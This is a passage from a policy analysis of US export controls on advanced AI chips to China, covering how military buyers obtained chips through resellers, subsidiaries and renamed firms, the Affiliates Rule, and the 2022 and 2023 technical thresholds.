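A real list would also cover less than the table shows, because its makers would not know in advance who will win. In 2021 BIS could easily have guessed that China Electronics Technology Group would win contracts in 2023, but it had much less chance of guessing the names of the 1,222 organizations that would win one each. Bidding records would help a little, since the notices name up to three bidders and a company that lost one military contract may well try for another. But 3,789 organizations submitted bids, so including them all would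 more than double the length of the list.

By Kot's count, the number of Chinese organizations on the BIS Entity List for military reasons rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. But 712 is less than half the number of organizations that won AI contracts from the PLA in two years, and BIS was also listing companies that had nothing to do with AI.

Listing the big defense companies and their institutes does much to slow the main weapons programs. But if the controls are meant to keep the PLA from getting any advanced chips, small unlisted companies are a serious gap, because they can order the same GPUs as large ones.

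### Universities

The Seven Sons universities are an easy case. McFaul and colleagues found that all seven won AI contracts from the PLA, 114 in total. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33 of them, including one for a system that helps people and machines make decisions together. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how swarms of underwater drones should reorganize during a mission. A seller who shipped AI chips to one of these universities in the 2020s would have had difficulty claiming not to know about its military work.

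The Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to classify because it is a huge research organization whose institutes work on many subjects. Together they won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million, more contracts than any other research institution. BIS has listed some institutes separately, including the Shenyang Institute of Automation in June 2022 and an optics institute in Changchun in January 2025. The academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing won five contracts and holds patents on air combat algorithms. Treating the whole academy as a military end user would be simple for sellers, but it would also include institutes that do no military work.

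Military ties are harder still to recognize at ordinary civilian universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Both have signed cooperation agreements with defense companies, so a careful seller might have been suspicious. Few sellers would have suspected East China Normal University, which won five contracts, or Beijing University of Technology, which won three, including one for hardware to help drone swarms navigate.

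These universities allow a rough test of a real screening tool. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, publishes a tracker that rates more than 150 Chinese research institutions by the risk that working with them will help China's military. McFaul and colleagues checked its ratings for the 51 universities that won at least two AI contracts. The tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and left out eight.

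A seller who refused every university with a high or very high rating would have caught 29 of the 51, or 57 percent. Refusing every institution in the tracker would have raised this to 84 percent, but would also have meant turning away universities the think tank considered low risk. The eight universities missing from the tracker would still have gotten through. This is a relatively favorable test, because no comparable tracker covers thousands of small software companies.

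Sellers can't rely much on a university's stated purpose for a chip either. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, reports that universities have used their academic status to justify importing restricted chips.

Sometimes a seller could know a lot about a company and still not know whether to classify it as civilian or military. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, pledged in 2022 not to weaponize its machines. Two years later, Chinese state television showed its robot dogs carrying rifles in a military exercise. Unitree says it has always been a civilian business and that others modified the robots. In *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, Sun (2026) thinks this is basically true. He read the 364-page prospectus for Unitree's stock market listing and found no mention of the military.

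Nearly 30 universities have bought Unitree's products, including two of the Seven Sons, and one university recorded a purchase as being for weapons science. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also mentions PLA procurement documents that request Unitree robot dogs and DJI drones. The 2020 rule covers organizations whose activities are "intended" to support military uses, and a lawyer could argue either side of whether that makes Unitree a military end user.

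Sun concludes that China's subsidies, university sales and standards committees will eventually draw every successful company in a strategic industry into military work. One robot maker is not much evidence for so broad a claim, but the example does support the narrower point that better information about buyers wouldn't settle every case.

### A screening example

A hypothetical example shows why screening is difficult even with a fairly good method. Suppose 10,000 Chinese organizations want to buy AI chips and 3 percent of them serve the military. That share is close to an official Chinese figure, cited by Kot, that less than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. Suppose also that a seller's screen catches 60 percent of the military buyers, about the same share as the university tracker, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the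 others.

There are 300 military buyers and 9,700 civilian ones. The screen flags 180 of the military buyers and misses 120. It also flags 485 civilian buyers, so only 180 of its 665 flags, or 27 percent, are correct. Although the screen is right about 95 percent of civilian buyers, most of the buyers it flags are civilians because there are so many more of them.

A buyer that passes the screen has about a 1.3 percent chance of serving the military, down from 3 percent before screening. But 120 military buyers can still order chips without a license.

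The seller could tighten the screen. Besides buyers with a PLA contract on record, it might flag any buyer that has worked with a defense university, and then any buyer with a state investor. Each change would catch more military buyers and more civilian ones. The rates for the stricter screens in this table are also made up.

| Screen | Military buyers caught | Military buyers missed | Civilian buyers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
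| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (catches 60%, wrongly flags 5%) | 180 | 120 | 485 | 27% |
| Stricter (80%, 15%) | 240 | 60 | 1,455 | 14% |
| Very strict (95%, 40%) | 285 | 15 | 3,880 | 7% |
| Flag everyone | 300 | 0 | 9,700 | 3% |

The last row shows the strictest possible screen, which is a country-wide limit. It catches every military buyer that orders under its own name from a seller who obeys the rule.

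Moving from the original screen to the stricter one flags about 16 extra civilian buyers for each extra military buyer caught. That ratio rises to about 54 at the next step and 388 at the final step, a country-wide limit. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the last 15 military buyers could do, and on what happens to a buyer after the screen flags it. A civilian buyer may lose only a few months if BIS reviews each application on its merits, but if BIS almost always refuses, the buyer loses the chips and the American company loses the sale.

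If closer fusion raised the share of buyers serving the military from 3 percent to 10 percent, the original screen would flag 1,050 buyers, 600 of them correctly. The flags would be much more accurate, but the screen would also miss 400 military buyers instead of 120. Closer fusion therefore strengthens the case for a country-wide limit, because a list would miss more military buyers and a blanket rule would affect fewer civilian ones. The 2019 estimate for private high-tech companies was about 2 percent, well below the 10 percent assumed here.

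Better information could catch as many military buyers as a stricter standard while wrongly flagging fewer civilians. Suppose BIS translated the PLA's contract notices and gave sellers a searchable database, and that a screen based on it caught 80 percent of the military buyers while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the civilians. It would miss 60 military buyers, as many as the stricter screen in the table, but flag 194 civilians instead of 1,455. McFaul and colleagues similarly call for better tools to assess individual organizations, and warn that blanket restrictions on research ties with Chinese universities could do damage. Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by CSET, that there was momentum behind "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

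Even the US government sometimes struggles to defend its decision to call a company a Chinese military company. The Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on its list of such companies, then removed it after Xiaomi sued. According to Kot, some analysts suspect that the department backs down in such disputes to protect classified intelligence, so the removal doesn't prove that the listing was a mistake. An ordinary chip seller would have to make the same judgment without any classified intelligence.

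The example assumes that military buyers don't change their behavior and that each organization buys only for itself. Both assumptions make screening look more effective than it would be. Military buyers would learn what sellers screen for and stop advertising their PLA work, and any of the 120 that got through could place orders for the 180 that didn't.

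## How did barred buyers get American technology through intermediaries and affiliates?

A military buyer that an American seller would refuse can have another company place the order. Supporters of a country-wide limit argue that this was so easy before 2022 that barring named buyers achieved little. There is good evidence that it was easy, because resellers took orders from the PLA, companies linked to barred ones kept buying, and a military university bought chip-design tools under another name. There is much less evidence about how many chips the PLA got this way.

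### The PLA's chip orders in 2020

*Silicon Twist*, CSET's June 2022 study of the PLA's chip orders, provides the most direct evidence. CSET examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. CSET also looked for orders of high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, such as Huawei's HiSilicon, and found none.

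The study identified seven Chinese suppliers, some of them licensed distributors of American chips. None of the seven was on the Entity List when the study came out, though about 500 Chinese firms were, according to *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022), an account of the study in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

The study shows that the PLA used intermediaries, but not that it used them to evade American controls. Probably none of the 97 chips needed a license. Armies everywhere buy computers through dealers, and the PLA may have used these ones simply because they had the stock. Still, the dealers were already in place, and tighter rules on the PLA alone would not have removed them.

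CSET concluded that end-user controls were "likely insufficient" to limit the PLA's access to AI chips. It expected other vendors to replace any suppliers targeted in a crackdown, and chips are hard to track once they ship. It also noted that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which buy American chips themselves. The PLA then benefits from the chips without ordering them, and an end-user rule doesn't block the chip sale unless the developer itself counts as a military end user.

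The contracts show that the chips were ordered, but not whether they arrived. Ninety-seven chips would fill only about a dozen servers with eight GPUs each, which is enough for a laboratory to do useful research but too few for a large AI data center. The real total may be much higher, because the PLA doesn't publish all its contracts.

CSET warned against an embargo on chips, which it said would alienate American partners in Asia and endanger the American chip industry. Chinese buyers accounted for about a quarter of the world's AI chip consumption, and according to The Epoch Times, the study estimated 2021 sales to China at between $2.5 billion and $5 billion. CSET preferred that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea together adopt controls based on a chip's technical features. The study therefore supports requiring a license for powerful chips whoever the buyer is, but not refusing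 nearly every application.

### Resale by an unlisted company

One of the seven suppliers was Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin. In April 2020 it won a contract to supply Nvidia Titan V graphics processors to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Nvidia's website listed Sitonholy as a partner, and the company described itself as an authorized distributor. Its customers included 80 percent of the Chinese universities working on AI, according to The Epoch Times.

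That made Sitonholy very hard to screen. A supplier that refused to deal with it would have lost a route to most of China's academic AI researchers, while one that sold to it had to trust it to turn away the PLA. Sitonholy knew that the Academy of Military Sciences was a customer, but its suppliers may well not have known.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put Sitonholy on the Entity List in April 2024, four years after the contract and 22 months after CSET published its study. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024) says that the company had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernization.

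Another of the contracts suggests that a listed supplier is easy to replace. In August 2020, Beijing Hengsheng Technology won an order to supply Nvidia and Xilinx processors to a subsidiary of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which makes missiles and spacecraft. The company's two contact email addresses also appeared in the registrations of dozens of other technology consultancies in Beijing. The Epoch Times treats the company as a front, but the addresses could also belong to an agent who files paperwork for many unrelated clients. In either case, registering a new company is clearly easy.

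A chipmaker can write restrictions into its agreements with resellers, but it depends on the resellers to apply them. The Wire China reported in July 2026 on SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller that has posted Nvidia's letter of authorization on its website. The letter mentions restrictions on end users and end uses. Just below it, SinoInfo lists its partners, including two of China's largest missile makers. The list doesn't show that SinoInfo sold them Nvidia chips, but it suggests that having military customers didn't prevent a company from becoming an authorized reseller.

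### Why one willing reseller is enough

Suppose a barred laboratory can approach 100 resellers, and each has a 2 percent chance of agreeing to supply it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 refuse is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. The laboratory therefore has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one willing reseller.

The next table shows what different kinds of enforcement would do to that figure. The inputs are invented.

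| Situation | Resellers available | Chance that each agrees | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 2% | 87% |
| BIS lists seven resellers | 93 | 2% | 85% |
| BIS lists half of them | 50 | 2% | 64% |
| Resellers become half as willing | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| Resellers become a quarter as willing | 100 | 0.5% | 39% |

Listing seven resellers, the number CSET found, hardly helps. Making every reseller half as willing to sell to barred buyers helps about as much as listing 50 of them, so a punishment that deters resellers in general could help more than a longer list.

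The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that resellers decide independently. Real resellers buy from many of the same wholesalers and hear about the same prosecutions, so they are likely to become bolder or more cautious together. Suppose that in one year out of five enforcement is lax and each reseller has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, while in the other four years nobody agrees. The average chance is still 2 percent, but the laboratory succeeds in only about one year out of five. It can try again the next year, though, and the PLA doesn't have to approach resellers one by one, because it publishes tenders and resellers respond.

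Finding one reseller is also enough only if the order is small. A dealer who can pass on four graphics cards without attracting attention might not manage 4,000, so the calculation applies much better to a research laboratory than to a military data center.

Under a list of barred buyers, a willing reseller in China can legally import as many chips as it can pay for. Under a country-wide limit, it can't import them without a license, so it needs a smuggler or an existing stock. This makes the chips harder for a barred buyer to get, but the buyer can still look for a willing reseller in another country.

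### Subsidiaries and successors

A barred company with a subsidiary may not need an outside reseller. Fenwick explains that BIS's lists historically did not extend to companies owned by a listed company. The law treated a subsidiary as a separate buyer, so a seller could deal with it as if the parent weren't listed, but still needed a license if it knew the goods were going on to the parent.

Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, had worked with Nvidia since 2009. In March 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Inspur's parent company, Inspur Group, to the Entity List. Suppliers then tried to work out whether they also had to stop selling to Inspur's subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. BIS settled the question for six subsidiaries two years later, when its *Additions to the Entity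 List* (2025) named five in China and one in Taiwan. BIS accused them of helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods.

Reuters couldn't determine whether American companies had supplied the subsidiaries in the meantime. The country-wide limit was in force throughout those two years, so the subsidiaries in China still needed a license for the most powerful AI chips. The gap left open only trade in weaker chips and other components.

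BIS's 2025 notice did not name Inspur's California company, which had renamed itself Aivres after the 2023 listing. Aivres kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror, an Indian newspaper summarizing a New York Times investigation. Asia Times, citing the same investigation, reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the machines ultimately served Chinese customers. These sums are far larger than any in CSET's contracts, but they concern commercial access through other countries and don't by themselves show use by the PLA.

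Nettrix, another server maker, started up in December 2019, six months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the supercomputer maker Sugon. Asia Times, citing an August 2024 New York Times article, reported that all of Nettrix's top executives came from Sugon and that it sold servers containing Nvidia and Intel chips to sanctioned Chinese organizations. BIS, which listed Nettrix in March 2025, said the company had worked on exascale supercomputers, the fastest class of machine, and had provided Sugon with significant manufacturing capabilities.

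Asia Times says Nettrix's founders set it up to get around the sanctions. The six-month gap looks suspicious, but executives also have ordinary reasons to leave a company that has just lost its American suppliers, and a company they start elsewhere will naturally resemble the old one. The founders' motives matter less for the chip controls than what Nettrix did for Sugon afterward.

The pattern may already be repeating. The Wire China found that Changkuai, a server company that says it was founded in 2023, uses a website registration number belonging to Hygon. BIS listed Hygon, a chip designer whose top shareholder is Sugon, in 2019. Three people named on Changkuai's patents also appear on patents from Sugon and Nettrix. These links don't prove that Sugon controls Changkuai, but a careful seller would want an explanation.

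### A military university under another name

A barred buyer can also keep placing its own orders under another name. Cadence, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. According to the Justice Department, it sold design tools between 2015 and 2021 to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS had listed in February 2015.

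The customer's name in Cadence's English records was Central South CAD Center. A few months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Employees in China hid the connection from the company's export compliance staff.

The salespeople already knew who the customer was, so better information about Chinese buyers would not have prevented the sales. The scheme also did not depend on military-civil fusion, because the university was entirely military. A list of barred names works only if the people filling in the forms are honest or expect to be caught. In this case, the penalty came four years after the sales ended.

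A country-wide license requirement for the same tools would have made the false name less useful, because an order from Central South CAD Center would have needed a license too. But a salesperson willing to hide a customer from the compliance department might also lie on a license application. The case is only indirect evidence about chips, because design tools help a university develop its own processors, which is valuable to a military supercomputing program but different from receiving finished AI chips.

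### The Affiliates Rule

BIS eventually tried to close the gap for subsidiaries without naming each one. On September 30, 2025, it published a rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, that extended its restrictions on listed companies to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them. The Treasury Department already had a similar rule for its financial sanctions.

The rule counts both direct and indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed owners, according to JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a server maker, and the server maker owns 50 percent of a reseller, the rule covers both the server maker and the reseller. If two listed companies own 30 percent and 25 percent of a software firm, the rule covers the firm because their combined stake is 55 percent.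 If the smaller stake were 15 percent, the total would be 45 percent and the rule would not apply.

Sellers could no longer rely on checking a customer's name. They also had to find out who owned the customer, and who owned those owners. BIS made the rule effective immediately, with only a limited temporary exemption. Fenwick notes that this was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership data. Beijing's restrictions on foreign access to company registers must have made it harder.

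It's unclear how many firms the rule reached, since BIS defined them by ownership instead of naming them. Thomson Reuters reports BIS's estimate that suspending the rule for a year would avoid about 245 license applications. That figure is a poor guide to the number of firms, because one affiliate might need several licenses, and many sellers would drop a customer rather than apply for a license they expected BIS to refuse. BIS had suspected that sellers were doing this under the old military end-use rule.

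On October 9, 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China greatly expanded its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea. The United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its October controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The American suspension began on November 10, after the rule had been in force for six weeks.

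The timing and the exchange suggest that China was retaliating at least partly for the Affiliates Rule. But China had introduced its first rare-earth controls of the year in April and had reason to want more leverage before the summit, so it might have expanded them anyway. The United States gave up the Affiliates Rule, which was meant to fix its list, and kept the country-wide limit on chips for the time being. China evidently didn't treat the longer list as a moderate alternative to a country-wide limit. A rule that covers every kind of American good for many companies can hurt China more than a limit on a few powerful chips.

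The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but their governments still disagreed about AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). As of early December 2026, the rule remains suspended and will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again.

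### Would the Affiliates Rule have stopped these sales?

Even in full force since 2015, the rule would have caught only some of these buyers.

| Case | Goods | Timing | Would the Affiliates Rule have applied? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sitonholy, reseller to the PLA | AI chips | Contract in 2020, listing in 2024 | No, unless listed organizations owned half of it |
| Inspur's six subsidiaries | American goods for supercomputers | Parent listed in 2023, subsidiaries in 2025 | Yes, for those at least half owned by Inspur Group |
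| Aivres, Inspur's California company | Servers with AI chips | 2024 to 2026 | No, because it is not a foreign company |
| Nettrix, founded by former Sugon executives | Servers with AI chips | Founded in 2019, listed in 2025 | Only if Sugon or other listed companies owned half of it |
| Cadence's sales to the military university | Chip-design tools | 2015 to 2021 | It would have added nothing, because BIS had already listed the university |

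Sitonholy's contract is the only clear evidence of AI chip orders placed before October 2022. Cadence's sales also predate that month, but they involved design tools. Nettrix existed by then, but BIS and the press exposed its role later. The Inspur cases all happened under the country-wide limit.

Inspur's foreign subsidiaries fit the Affiliates Rule best. The rule would have restricted any majority-owned subsidiary as soon as BIS listed the parent, two years before BIS listed the six subsidiaries themselves. But the notice that lists the six does not give Inspur Group's stake in each. A parent can control a company with much less than half the shares if the rest are spread among many holders, and the rule would have missed such a subsidiary.

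Aivres would have escaped for a different reason, because it is in California and the rule covered only "certain foreign entities" (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). A chip that Nvidia sells to Aivres there has not yet left the country. Who receives Aivres's exports matters more, and BIS later had to write separate rules on where the owners of AI chips have their headquarters.

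An ownership test can miss companies like Nettrix. Its reported links to Sugon are through people, premises and manufacturing, none of which count toward the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent ownership threshold. Rithmax, a server company in Xiamen, is an even clearer example. It has registered phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and at least 22 of the inventors named in its patent applications share names with inventors at one of those subsidiaries. Yet The Wire China's ownership data show that local government funds in Xiamen own all of Rithmax. If that is accurate, a seller applying the rule correctly would have cleared the company.

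Companies in which a listed firm holds only a minority stake can also fall outside the rule. Brite Semiconductor, a Chinese chip designer, has bought American software and has provided design services to at least six Chinese military suppliers, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Sawt Beirut. Its second-largest shareholder is SMIC, a chipmaker on the Entity List. As the second-largest shareholder, SMIC can't hold a majority, so the rule would cover Brite only if other listed owners brought the combined stake to at least half.

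BIS could catch more of these companies by lowering the ownership threshold to 25 percent, or by considering shared executives and addresses as well as ownership. But a lower threshold would also restrict more firms that merely have a listed investor, and considering executives and addresses would again require sellers to make the kind of judgments that the 50 percent threshold was meant to avoid.

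Ownership tests do little to stop sales through independent resellers like Sitonholy. BIS could require resellers to report their customers and could cut off any reseller that refused, but it would still have to verify the reports inside China, where US officials need Beijing's approval for every end-use check.

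## What did the United States decide in October 2022, and what reasons did it give?

The October 2022 rule began restricting the most powerful AI chips based on two of their published specifications rather than on who was buying them. BIS justified the change mostly by describing what China's military does with advanced computers. It mentioned military-civil fusion twice, and it used the more direct mention to explain a different part of the rule.

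### The August letters

The US government took a first step six weeks earlier, on August 26, 2022, when it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 to China or Russia. The requirement also covered the forthcoming H100 and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia set out these terms in a regulatory filing, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The government also told AMD to stop shipping its best AI chip, the MI250, to China, but AMD believed it could keep selling the older MI100, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022).

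Officials told both companies that the chips might go to a military end use or a military end user. The old military end-use rule uses the same language, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, traces the Nvidia letter to that rule. The rule lets BIS tell a company directly that certain sales need a license because the risk of military use is unacceptable. BIS rarely sends such letters.

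BIS was therefore using a rule about military buyers to restrict sales to everyone in China. Nvidia needed a license to sell an A100 to a Chinese hospital, even if nobody suspected the hospital. This reasoning is close to the argument that military buyers are too hard to separate from other buyers, because it treats the whole country as a diversion risk. But the explanation Nvidia reported includes only the risk, not evidence of how often diversion happened.

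The letters were also clumsy. Each bound only the company that received it, so a rival with a similar chip could have kept selling until BIS wrote to it too. They also initially disrupted work unrelated to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reports that within days the government had to authorize Nvidia to continue developing the H100 in China and to keep filling orders through Hong Kong for another year. Nvidia still needed a license to sell the chips to Chinese customers, and McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, put the sales at risk at up to $400 million.

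### A license for every buyer in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the general rule on October 7, and the parts on chips took effect two weeks later. BIS (2022) accepted public comments only after the rule was in force, and asked whether the chip controls should be broader.

The rule added two categories to the Commerce Control List. Category 3A090 covers powerful chips of any type, including GPUs and chips designed for a single purpose. Category 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a seller can't avoid the rule by putting the chips in a server. BIS also covered equally powerful chips in other categories, such as chips with encryption functions.

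Anyone who exports these goods to China or transfers them within China needs a license. A Chinese reseller that wants to pass a controlled chip to a university must therefore apply for one, regardless of what it knows about the university.

BIS set a presumption of denial for nearly all license applications. It made an exception for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. Chips had no such exception, so an American company that wanted A100s for its own office in Shanghai faced the same presumption as a Chinese company.

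BIS expected companies to file about 1,600 license applications a year under the new requirements for chips and computers, even though they had good reason to expect refusals. The forecast may reflect how many sales the new rule covered.

The rule still allowed some trade. Sellers could repair chips already lawfully in China and update the chips' software, as long as the owners were still using them legally. Foreign companies could also keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere, under a temporary license that ran until April 2023. The rule was meant to stop new purchases and did little about the A100s that Chinese companies already had.

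### Where BIS drew the line

A chip had to meet two thresholds to fall into category 3A090. The first was a computing power score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times bit length. BIS now calls this score total processing performance (TPP).

Bit length matters because a chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The seller has to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, but can leave out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

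A chip meets the second threshold if it can exchange data with other chips, excluding certain memory chips, at a total of at least 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. This speed matters for large AI models because developers split the training across many chips, which have to keep sending one another their results.

BIS evidently set the thresholds with the A100 in mind. The chip performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, about 4 percent above the threshold. Its transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

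Multiplying 624 by 8 takes a few seconds, and a customs officer can check the answer. Searching for a university's navy contract takes far longer.

### Chips from foreign factories

BIS also closed the gap that had let sellers in Taiwan supply the PLA without an American license. Its new foreign direct product rule applies to a chip made abroad if three conditions hold:

1. The chip is powerful enough for category 3A090.
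2. The manufacturer made it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on equipment derived from such technology.
3. The seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into certain equipment going there.

In practice, the second condition excludes very little. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law, notes that all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States. The third condition still depends on what the seller knows, but only about where the chip is going.

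The rule also limits Chinese companies that design their own chips. A designer headquartered in China may need an American license to send a factory abroad the technology for making a chip above the threshold, if it created that technology with certain American software. BIS justified this limit by saying that chips designed by Chinese organizations had been diverted in the past to support military modernization.

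### The 28 organizations

BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organizations that it had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They included the seven national supercomputing centers mentioned earlier, the National University of Defense Technology, Sugon, Phytium and iFlytek. They also included three of the Seven Sons universities: Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University.

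These organizations already needed a license for anything under American jurisdiction. The October rule extended that jurisdiction to many more foreign-made goods when one of the 28 was involved in the deal. The goods included electronics and computers well below the new threshold, if the maker had used the specified American technology. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts come from factories outside the United States, where ordinary export controls wouldn't reach them.

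According to *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology* (Kannan and Rizvi, 2022), 23 of the 28 faced a presumption of denial. The others had slightly looser terms. For SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, BIS would still judge some goods case by case, including those for treating infectious disease.

This was essentially the Huawei method applied to a longer list. The rule covered named users and applied to factories in Taiwan. It was narrower than the country-wide limit, and BIS had never before tried it on military buyers of AI chips. BIS introduced both measures in the same document, so nobody can now tell how well the narrower one would have worked alone.

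### Supercomputers

The rule also concerns supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 65 feet long, 64 feet wide and ten feet high.

A seller needs a license for many chips and computers, including ones below the 3A090 threshold, if it knows they will go into such a machine or help maintain it. BIS applies a presumption of denial to these license applications too, and allows no license exceptions.

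This is an end-use control, but the use doesn't have to be military. It covers a supercomputer for forecasting typhoons as well as one for designing warheads. BIS had therefore removed the hardest question in the old military rule, which was whether the use was military, but the control still depended on what the seller knew.

An A100 can perform up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,100 chips of that speed would reach 100 petaflops. A buyer could order 500 such chips from each of eleven distributors and build the machine without telling any of them about it. This wouldn't matter for chips above the 3A090 threshold, because every sale needs a license anyway, but for weaker chips BIS would still be relying on the distributors to ask what the buyer was building.

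### What stayed open

Sellers could still supply chips below the threshold to most Chinese buyers without a license. BIS created a lower category for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or transfer at least 150 gigabytes per second. It generally required a license for these chips only when they were exported to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

The old rules about users and uses still applied to sales of the weaker chips. The lower category belongs to a group of electronics that the military end-use rule had covered since 2020, so it became harder for a company to argue that its GPUs were outside that rule. A seller that knew the PLA wanted a mid-range GPU now clearly needed a license.

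The Titan V processors that the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences ordered through Sitonholy in 2020 would have been in this lower category. Nvidia advertised the Titan V at 110 trillion 16-bit operations per second for AI work, which gives a score of 1,760, below the country-wide limit of 4,800. To stop that sale, American officials would still have needed a supplier who knew who Sitonholy's customer was.

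The October rule took the most powerful chips out of the old end-user system but left most of the chips a military laboratory might want under it. That makes sense if the main worry is large AI data centers and supercomputers, but less sense if the aim is to keep the PLA from getting any useful AI chip.

### The A800

In its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), Nvidia told investors that it had offered Chinese customers alternatives that didn't need a license, such as the new A800.

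The A800 has the same computing power as the A100, but Nvidia reduced its transfer rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule required a license only for chips that reached both thresholds, so lowering the transfer rate was enough to avoid the requirement.

| Measure | 2022 threshold | A100 | A800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Transfer rate in gigabytes per second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
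| License needed for any buyer in China in 2022? | Only if both thresholds are met | Yes | No |

How much the buyer lost depended on how much time the chips spent exchanging data. Suppose a training run on A100s takes 100 hours, with 80 spent calculating and 20 spent sending results over these links. The A800's links take 600/400 = 1.5 times as long, so the 20 hours become 30 and the whole run takes 110 hours, or 10 percent longer. A buyer who used each chip separately would lose almost nothing.

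A developer whose chips spend half their time waiting for data would lose 25 percent. These shares are invented, and real systems can do some of the calculating and sending at the same time, which would reduce the penalty. The A800 was still a good substitute for many purposes, and under the October rule Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese buyers without asking BIS for permission.

Nvidia did nothing improper by designing the A800 to fall just below the threshold BIS had published. It had Chinese customers and good reason to build them the best chip the rules allowed. It could also announce the chip openly, whereas a buyer who hides a military contract has to lie to someone. Technical limits therefore stop buyers from evading the rules by hiding military ties, but they encourage companies to design chips just below the threshold, so BIS has to keep revising the limits.

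### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap a year later, in October 2023, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the transfer rate from the test. The rule kept the calculation of computing power, now called TPP, and the threshold of 4,800, so the A800's score of 4,992 was enough by itself to bring the chip under the controls. A regulatory filing from Nvidia (2023) lists the A800 and the H800, its equivalent for the newer H100, among the chips covered.

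With a limit on TPP alone, a company could also have evaded the rule by splitting a large chip into several smaller ones, selling them separately and letting the buyer connect them. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now faced the full restriction if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

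The A100 has about 826 square millimeters of silicon, so its density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04, just above the new threshold. If Nvidia had split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the silicon, about 275 square millimeters, so its density would still be 6.04 and the restriction would apply.

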